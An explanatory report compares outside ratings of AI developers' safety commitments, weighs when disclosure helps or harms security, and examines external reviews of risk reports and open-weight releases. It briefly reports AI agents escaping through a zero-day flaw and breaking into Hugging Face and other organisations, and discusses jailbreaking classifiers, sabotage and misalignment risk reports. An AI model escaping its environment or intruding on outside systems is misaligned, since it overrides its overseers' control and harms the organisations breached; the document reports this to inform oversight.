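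The two scorers initially agreed on about 76% of their 480 decisions and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording in the pledge caused much of the disagreement. It is unclear, for instance, what a company must do to "protect children". Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two companies means very little.

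Wang and colleagues didn't always accept the accounts some companies had published of how they kept the pledge. Meta counted its public releases about its models' abilities and limitations as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce got no point for its bug bounty programme because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers recommended that other companies copy Anthropic's web page, which lists each commitment beside the actions the company says it took. They added that such a list doesn't establish that Anthropic met the researchers' standard.

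### What a zero can show

A zero for weight security means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of it. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero, because the signatories had promised to report publicly on their models but not on their security.

How much a reader can infer from a score of zero depends on how many companies publish what they do. Suppose 60 out of 100 companies run a programme to detect insider threats, and 12 of those 60 describe it publicly.

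- 12 companies would get the point (60 ÷ 5).
- The other 88 would get zero, and 48 of them would have a programme.
- The chance that a company with a zero has a programme would be about 55% (48 ÷ 88), only a little below the 60% for all companies.

If four in five companies with programmes described them, 52 companies would get zero and only 12 of those would have a programme, so the chance that a company with a zero has one would fall to 23%. A rater can learn much more from a company's silence when most companies with good security are willing to talk about it.

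Wang and colleagues accept that a company may keep its promises without publishing evidence, and that full disclosure about security could weaken it. They respond that at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators for weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without harm. This is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but a score of zero is still not strong evidence of poor security.

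A score of zero is more informative when a company promised to publish something, because a report that nobody outside the company has seen doesn't keep that promise. Only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting their safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others may not have released a model powerful enough to fall under the pledge.

### The wording of safety frameworks

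SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades the text of companies' safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a July 2025 round in which SaferAI applied 65 criteria, scoring each from 0% for a practice the framework doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary one. SaferAI graded twelve frameworks the same way in its December 2025 study, giving equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them.

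Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and acknowledges that low scores may be natural for a young field.

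SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice in the twelve frameworks on every criterion. This is a fairer target than 100%, because each necessary provision already appears in at least one framework.

SaferAI gives more marks for "we will" than for "we may consider". That partly explains why Google DeepMind placed fifth, since its framework leaves many decisions to the company. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said after the July round that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. Grading promises by their firmness is reasonable, though it could penalise a company that does careful work without promising to continue it.

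SaferAI acknowledges that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model. A company might also ignore its own framework, and SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. But SaferAI says it chose practices that companies ought to document, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. It adds that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company with a thin policy from a careless one with a detailed policy.

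SaferAI, which did the ratings, had also helped write the framework of G42, the company it ranked third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

SaferAI's scores barely moved between July and December 2025. Anthropic's fell from 35% to 34% and xAI's from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI's stayed at 33%. Scores had changed more between October 2024 and July 2025, when Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's fell and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. But in 2024 SaferAI had also counted research papers and system cards, and it later graded only frameworks. A company that published a lot of research could therefore lose marks without weakening its policy.

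Some companies have since replaced the frameworks that SaferAI graded in December, and it updated its ratings again in July 2026.

### Disclosure about models and their makers

Transparency has its own rating, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Researchers from several universities score companies on 100 indicators, most of which have little to do with severe risks. One example in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. Other indicators concern copyright in the training data, the size of the model and how people use it.

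In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

IBM's score of 95 is strong evidence that the company discloses a great deal, because the raters could read the disclosures themselves, but it isn't evidence that IBM's model is safe. A company could score very well by describing a model with weak safeguards in complete detail. Similarly, OpenAI's zero for information about its model doesn't mean the company broke a safety promise, since a developer can publish the results of its biology tests while keeping the model's size secret.

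The raters depend partly on the companies' cooperation. They ask each company for a report on the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted one, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The raters compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and used an AI agent to look for material they had missed. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report was 30%, down from 74% the year before. A company that declines may lose points for information that is public but hard to find.

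The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest result, but the drop of 17 points exaggerates how much companies changed. Four companies were new to the index, and all scored below the average:

- Total for all 13 companies: 13 × 41 = 533
- Total for the four newcomers: 32 + 26 + 14 + 14 = 86
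- Average for the nine returning companies: (533 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 50

The newcomers therefore pulled the average down by about nine points. The raters had also replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy, so a returning company could score lower even if it published the same information as before. The largest falls still look like real declines relative to other companies, since Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37 under the same changes, while IBM and the company Writer both improved significantly.

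### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the four ratings. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas. The experts graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F.

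| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- |
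| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | F | D- |

OpenAI narrowly fell from a C+ to a C, scoring 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven experts graded all six areas, raising about three of their 42 grades by one step would have kept it at a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or a few harsh grades lowered the average.

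The overall grade also covers much that companies never promised in their frameworks. One area, "existential safety", covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that area, and without it Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-. Other indicators cover privacy, military work and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These may be good tests of a responsible company, but Anthropic's C+ doesn't measure the share of its promises that it kept.

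Experts can consider developments that a fixed checklist might miss. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause. One expert judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios covered the weakened pledges in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still got the panel's best grade for its framework because the experts also credited its detailed definitions, thresholds and outside reviews.

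The institute's framework grades are only partly independent confirmation of SaferAI's ratings, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence. Its own experts did all the scoring. They seem to have been more lenient about absolute quality, since a B- sounds much better than 34%, but they were also reading newer versions of several frameworks.

Companies could answer a 35-question survey from the institute, which counts answering it as one of the indicators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, and it said that some of this testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks earlier. A company that did the same without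 disclosing it would have avoided that criticism.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough.

### Meta under four ratings

Meta shows how far a company's position can depend on what the raters examined.

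| Rating | What the raters examined | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of conduct up to the end of 2024 | 66.7%, joint fifth of 16, with 0% for weight security |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | The wording of its safety framework | 21%, fourth of 12 |
| Stanford CRFM, December 2025 | Disclosure about the company and its model Llama 4 | Bottom half of 13, down 29 points in a year |
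| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Experts' judgement of a wide range of evidence | D+, fourth of nine, up from sixth |

In 2023, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked Meta's Llama 2 highest for transparency. By 2025, Meta had dropped to fifth among the six companies scored in all three editions of the index. It still published its model's weights, so outsiders could study the model, but they had to rely on Meta to explain where the training data came from.

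The White House pledge on weight security covers unreleased weights, so it applies to Meta even though Meta gives its weights away. Meta scored zero because the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it protected its models before publishing them. The researchers also argue that policymakers should fit such commitments to each company's business, since a promise to guard weights matters less for a company that mostly uses other developers' models.

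SaferAI credited Meta with setting out specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's experts also praised this work, but they gave Meta a D- for current harms, citing its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. SaferAI read only Meta's framework, so that record couldn't affect its score.

The difference in method also changes Meta's position relative to Google DeepMind. SaferAI placed Meta one percentage point ahead, a gap too small to mean much when the scores depend on judgement. The institute's panel placed Google DeepMind well ahead, with a score of 2.01 against 1.32, after also considering its research and testing. SaferAI's scores are more useful for comparing what the companies have promised, and the panel's grades for comparing their wider records.

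### High scores and later failures

The incidents that came to light in 2026 are a rough test of whether high scores predict good conduct. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping the White House pledge and the second highest for its framework. In the summer 2026 index, two experts singled out OpenAI for testing the broadest range of risks. They couldn't have taken the break-in at Hugging Face into account, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, more than a month before it happened.

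SaferAI ranked Anthropic's framework first in December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the company the best score in every area that same month. At the time, contractors still had access to Anthropic's models without its biological weapons classifiers, which raters working from public documents could not have known.

These two cases don't show that high scores are worthless. The raters had warned that they couldn't see inside the companies, and the Future of Life Institute's panel identified internal use as a poorly examined risk before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish more about their failures than most of their competitors, so a company with an F and no disclosed incidents may have had either more or fewer failures than Anthropic.

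## When does publishing information weaken safety or security?

Outside raters reward companies for disclosing more, but some information would help people who want to misuse a model or steal it. Companies therefore reserve the right to redact what they publish. They also withhold information that would help competitors, and readers often can't tell which reason explains a gap in a report.

### What each kind of information gives an attacker

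The danger usually depends more on the level of detail than on the subject.

| Kind of information | Usually safe to publish | Could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Scores, pass marks and a description of the test | A model's full answer on making a nerve agent |
| Safeguard designs | What each layer is for | A copy of a classifier, or a jailbreak that still works |
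| Security controls | How strong an attacker the testers imitated, and whether they got in | Where the weights are, and which flaws remain |
| Training methods | What the company was training the model to do | Techniques for making a model more capable |
| Incident details | What happened, when, and to whom | A flaw that nobody has fixed yet |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 48.44% at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols is almost useless to a terrorist, but its correct answers might help a lot. Thieves can learn from a Critical rating which model is worth stealing, though anyone who uses a released model can soon see what it can do. Publishing the test questions causes a different problem, because later models may be trained on them, and the test would then no longer reliably measure what those models can do.

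Safeguards are harder to describe safely. Cryptographers publish the designs of their ciphers because a good cipher protects a message as long as the key stays secret. A classifier has no key, so an attacker with a copy could practise against it in private. Suppose a company bans an account after 20 blocked requests, and finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 failed attempts. On the public service, the attacker would lose 50 accounts, and the company could notice the attack at each ban. With a copy of the classifier, the attacker could make most of those attempts unseen. A general description reveals much less. Anthropic announced its four planned layers of safeguards in 2024, and knowing how many there are doesn't help an attacker get past them.

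Publishing some security details may help the defender. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it planned to place decoys in its systems, including fake model weights. A thief who has read this can't be sure that a stolen file is real, though publishing a list of the fake files would make the decoys useless.

The danger of publishing details about an incident often passes. OpenAI's agents escaped through a zero-day vulnerability, according to Anthropic's announcement of its own search for break-ins. Describing that flaw before the software's maker had fixed it would have given attackers a way in, but describing it afterwards is much less risky. This risk is a reason to delay publication until the flaw is fixed rather than to avoid publishing altogether.

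US lawmakers' questions to Anthropic about its incidents vary in the same way. In the follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and whether anyone had warned the company that such an incident might happen. A full answer to the first question could help an intruder navigate Anthropic's systems, while an answer to the second would not help an intruder, even if it embarrassed Anthropic.

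### Harm to the public and harm to the business

Training methods mostly interest other developers. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) distinguished between redacting text that would directly increase the risk of misuse and redacting commercially sensitive text whose benefit to the public was too small to justify disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material.

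One way to separate safety and security reasons for secrecy from commercial ones is to ask what a company would hide if it had no competitors. It would still hide a working recipe for a nerve agent, but it would have little reason to hide how much computing power it used.

The separation does not hold if faster competitors are themselves a danger to the public. Anthropic came close to arguing this in November 2026, when METR published a redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a similar defence by Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for implementing Anthropic's policy. He called the details commercially sensitive and said they could show other labs how to go faster, but acknowledged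 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Publishing information can help slower developers catch up, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks the race between developers is dangerous. But this argument would justify withholding almost anything useful that a leading developer knows, and the developer also has a commercial reason to withhold it. A company that relies on the argument should at least say which redacted information would help a terrorist and which would help a competitor.

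### The exceptions in the commitments

| Commitment | Reasons for withholding information | Must the company weigh the public benefit? | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publication would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Yes | More detail for trusted actors, "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety or intellectual property | No | Nothing specific |
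| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Law and contracts, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, or reasons not listed | No, but it aims to minimise redactions | To disclose that each redaction exists, and to try to give a brief reason |

The Seoul exception is the only one of the three with a balancing test, and its wording is ambiguous. The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments exempts disclosures that would raise risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If that phrase applies only to commercial secrets, a company may withhold anything that raises risk even slightly. If it applies to both, the company should still publish when the risk is small and the benefit large. The second reading is better, because nearly any detail about a safeguard could raise risk a little.

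Anthropic's four grounds for redaction are broad. Intellectual property includes any "confidential business information", and legal compliance includes contracts with third parties, so Anthropic could create a reason for redaction by signing a confidentiality agreement. But its promise to disclose every redaction is better than OpenAI's wording, because readers can see where information is missing and ask about it.

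OpenAI may also summarise, and readers can't see where a summary has left something out. Anthropic's promise has the same weakness, since it covers only material that was already in the report. Readers of Anthropic's February summary of the staff survey could not have known that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". A company can therefore mislead readers more easily with a loose summary than with a visible redaction.

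### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Anthropic promises a full external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out something a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, so readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree.

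| Highly capable model? | Significantly redacted? | Is a review mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, by at least one outside reviewer |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

A report without significant redactions arguably needs no special reviewer, because anybody can read it and object. The weak point is the third row of the table, where the public can't judge the heavily redacted report and Anthropic doesn't have to show the full version to anyone outside the company. A model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon falls in that row if it can't yet automate AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

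Different people decide whether each of the two conditions is met. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (McCandlish), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, but an outsider's opinion can't trigger the rule.

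Since April 2026, however, the trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the model can do. This makes the protection considerably stronger, provided the trustees use that power. But the review may be private, so the public might not learn what it found.

Anthropic's narrower rule, with two conditions, takes precedence over its table of plans. For models past the automated research threshold, the table lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" without mentioning redactions, but according to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy.

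In a mandatory review, the reviewers see nearly everything in the report. Anthropic may remove only what the law prohibits it from sharing or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It says it would not redact information merely because it is sensitive or might leak. But it may divide the sections among several reviewers, so no single outsider might read the whole report. Anthropic expects to answer follow-up questions but doesn't promise to provide any particular data.

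Reviewers must comment on the report's evidence and reasoning, any key claims they dispute, and ways to reduce the risks. They also judge the redactions, including whether Anthropic has reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the redacted material matters to any disagreement. They may not publish confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or architecture. Otherwise they can write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

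Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments might therefore come 37 days after the board received the report, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would already have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having reviewers finish before the board's own review.

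### The reviews so far

METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports before the rule existed and has reviewed several, but the rule does not appear to have required any of these reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts, answered further questions and asked whether its redactions were appropriate.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly. The public version left out five passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR was more critical in May of the evidence in the February Risk Report, and METR (2026) recommended a larger staff survey with more detailed answer options.

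Some reviews had weaker terms than the policy sets for mandatory ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. They had worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they expected different terms in future. A reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism in advance, even if the veto is never used.

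METR's November review of the section on automated research drew on much more private data. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of that section. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

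The public wording was defensible as a best guess. But it left out how close the estimate was to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which is part of the threshold for a highly capable model. No attacker could use the fact that the estimate was nearly two, and it's hard to see how a competitor could either. Anthropic could have told the public more with almost no risk to safety.

The two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report. Anthropic's policy is to ask for comments within 30 days in a mandatory review, but these two reviews were done under separate arrangements.

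### Telling a few people what the public can't know

Companies can publish one version for everyone and share a fuller one with a few trusted readers. Under the Seoul commitments, they "should still share" more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. Pulse Augur describes a METR proposal that lists government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients. METR also acknowledged that asking for disclosure at all might lead developers to avoid looking for risks they would then have to reveal.

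Anthropic went furthest in this direction in October 2026, when it began to give a METR team employee-like access to information. It also named the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture as partners. It aims to have evaluators understand its systems as well as it does.

Giving outside experts private access could resolve much of the conflict. The public doesn't need to read a recipe for a nerve agent if a competent chemist outside the company has read it and can say whether it would work. Private access has also exposed errors that public readers could not have found, such as the missing answer in the February survey. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

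However, they may have to rely on it for the main question. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the figure ranged from 1.1, which would be barely noticeable, to 2.9, which would be alarming. Brinsa reports that most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on about double, partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR wrote that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

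Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because the science of these risks is too young for outsiders to accept verdicts alone. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also helps people judge which evaluators are good, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

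Anthropic's rules for mandatory reviews partly address that last worry. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers must not have close personal ties to anyone there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The policy also advises against using teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewer, and an evaluator that wants to be chosen again has some reason to soften its criticism.

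Sharing information more widely also weakens security. If ten organisations each had a 1% chance a year of leaking a secret, and the chances were independent, the chance of a leak in any given year would be about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Trusted readers therefore need good security, and the most dangerous material can go to only a few of them.

Access to redacted information depends on who counts as trusted, as a dispute between Anthropic and the UK Parliament shows. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's November report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, calling the hidden information highly commercially sensitive and repeating that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted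 that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

In a reply with the same title, sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing material, but that it didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee with a duty to examine the risks. That seems right, because Anthropic's stated concern is what competitors would learn, and they would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. Anthropic could still argue that a parliamentary committee is more likely to leak than METR, but it didn't do so in its first letter.

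The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Anthropic is the United States. A British committee might still be a "trusted actor", but the company decides when sharing is appropriate, so the commitments wouldn't settle whether Anthropic should share information with the committee.

Tiered disclosure suits hazardous facts that an expert can check, such as whether a jailbreak works. It works less well for questions of interpretation, because two honest experts could read the same evidence differently and the public hears from only one of them.

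### When publication improves security

In both the White House and Seoul pledges, companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Outsiders can do this only if they know what to look for. The hundreds of people who have taken part in Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, need to know what counts as a successful jailbreak before they can find one. The company can then keep a report private until it has fixed the flaw, so attackers gain little from the process.

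Companies also learn from one another's publications. Cotra writes that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring. These documents usually lack the detail that would make them more helpful. Cotra says that people have tried to share such information privately between companies and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. If so, redacting the details of a safeguard to keep them from attackers may also keep them from other AI companies, the only others who could copy it.

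Evaluators also have to choose how much to publish about their own work. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the report's evidence about as well as its writers can.

The largest recent gain came from an embarrassing disclosure, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then urged other labs to do the same. If OpenAI had told only a confidential evaluator, the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into might never have found out.

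## What does wider or narrower access to a model cost?

A developer can publish a model's weights, offer the model through its own servers, admit a few testers, or keep it inside the company. Outsiders with access to the model can learn more than they could from the company's reports, because they can run their own tests and find problems the company missed. But criminals can use the same access to look for help with an attack. Wider access therefore generally increases transparency and weakens security, and it can improve or reduce safety.

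### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can look inside the model, retrain it and test it without asking permission. But the developer loses control over the safeguards, as it would if someone stole the weights. There is also no longer any point in guarding the published weights against theft, although unpublished versions still need protection. For example, Meta may test a version trained never to refuse, which would be more useful to a criminal than the public one.

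Meta changed course on open weights twice in 2026. People could download its earlier models for free, but Fortune (2026) reported in April that the new Muse Spark was mainly an in-house tool for the moment. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It released Muse Spark Open in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that two Apple desktop computers can run the whole model, so a user doesn't need anyone else's servers.

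When Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open, it kept its strongest models, launched three days earlier, closed. They are available only through Meta's own coding product and its service for software developers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping them closed, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

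In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends openness as a safety measure in its own right. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and argues that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not worked historically. He is concerned with who controls AI, while the frameworks mostly address what a criminal or the model itself might do. His argument is fairly strong for abilities that help both attackers and defenders, such as finding software flaws. It is weaker for biological weapons, because widespread access to the means to make a virus doesn't provide a vaccine against it.

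### Meta's test for an open release

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is safe enough to release if its risk after safeguards is "moderate or lower", meaning that the model couldn't substantially contribute to any route to catastrophe that Meta has identified. According to METR, the previous framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" such a route. The newer wording covers more models, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack that was already possible without it. By October Meta was calling its framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

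Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases, but an open release has to withstand stronger attackers. Meta assumes that attackers of a closed model can send prompts and use the best known jailbreaks, and that attackers of an open model can also train it further. Its testers therefore train open models in the dangerous subject themselves, to estimate the greatest capability an attacker could get from them.

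For cyberattack, testers first give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. Meta rates the model moderate or lower if its success rate is below 75% in every category. Having ten attempts makes it harder to stay below that threshold. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would have about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

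A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally High, and Meta won't release it in that form until it has undergone harder tests. Results that would confirm the rating include breaking into a realistic company network without setting off an alarm and producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser would probably count, so Meta could publish the weights of a comparable model only if its safeguards still worked after retraining.

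Meta also publishes minimum scores for safeguards, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't. On a test of questions that could support the development of biological weapons, its illustrative minimum is 80% refusals or other safe answers, falling to 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta may raise these minimums where the form of release increases the risk, and it should do so for open weights. At the 40% minimum, an attacker could get past the safeguards on 60% of attempts and so would need only a few tries, and nobody would be monitoring a model run on a home computer.

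The public evidence for Muse Spark Open is thinner than these rules suggest. In July, Meta (2026) reported that a related model, Muse Spark 1.1, rated High before safeguards in areas other than loss of control, and moderate or lower after "multi-layered" safeguards. Any safeguards that run on Meta's servers don't come with downloaded weights. Meta announced that the open model had received extra safety training, performed strongly across the risks Meta measured, and met the framework's thresholds for release. Meta didn't say in the announcement whether the safeguards had held after retraining, the attack that its framework adds for open weights.

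Meta pointed readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Its framework requires a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so publishing later isn't clearly a breach. But the delay matters more for an open model. If an outsider finds a serious mistake in a late report, a company can withdraw a closed model, but Meta can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

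Zuckerberg gives competition from Chinese open models as a reason for openness, but that competition has little effect on Meta's safety test. Meta counts an outcome as new if people couldn't achieve it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, so a dangerous ability still counts even if a DeepSeek model already has it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act doesn't cover frontier models, even when their weights are public.

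### NVIDIA's looser definition

NVIDIA also publishes weights, but its framework gives outsiders less to test. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) states that the company had no frontier models under development and would apply its existing risk framework to its advanced models. According to METR's December 2025 survey, the framework covers four potential risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Most of the other frameworks leave out discrimination, which is an everyday harm.

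The risk categories in NVIDIA's framework depend partly on a model's intended use, which is a poor guide to how an open model will be used because whoever downloads the weights decides that. METR found that the framework sets conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment. A company that publishes weights needs deployment conditions more, because it can't reverse a release but can resume development after a pause.

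NVIDIA's April 2026 licence lets people create and distribute altered versions of the models it covers, subject to its terms (NVIDIA, 2026). This is useful to a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records. Licence terms may discourage a company from misusing a model, since it could be sued, but they are unlikely to stop a criminal group.

### Letting testers in

Giving a few outside testers access to a model is a compromise between publishing its weights and asking the public to trust the company. How much the testers can find depends on the kind of access they get, and each kind creates something new to protect.

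| What testers receive | What they can find out | What needs protecting |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the safeguards stop ordinary attacks | Little beyond what any customer has |
| The model without its safeguards | What the model can do at full strength | Logins that would give a thief unrestricted help |
| Permission to retrain the model | Whether retraining removes refusals or adds dangerous skills | The new and possibly more dangerous version |
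| Records of the model's use inside the company | How it behaves during real work | Trade secrets, and flaws that nobody has fixed |

The UK's AI Security Institute had the second kind of access when it tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. With the public versions, it would have had trouble telling whether a model was unable to break into the network or had refused to try. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is close to the fourth kind.

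Government testers can also bring knowledge that private ones lack. Meta writes in its framework that it will have to work with government officials on certain catastrophic risks, because only they have the necessary expertise. A nonprofit may know a lot about how models behave but be unable to judge whether an answer about a weapon is correct.

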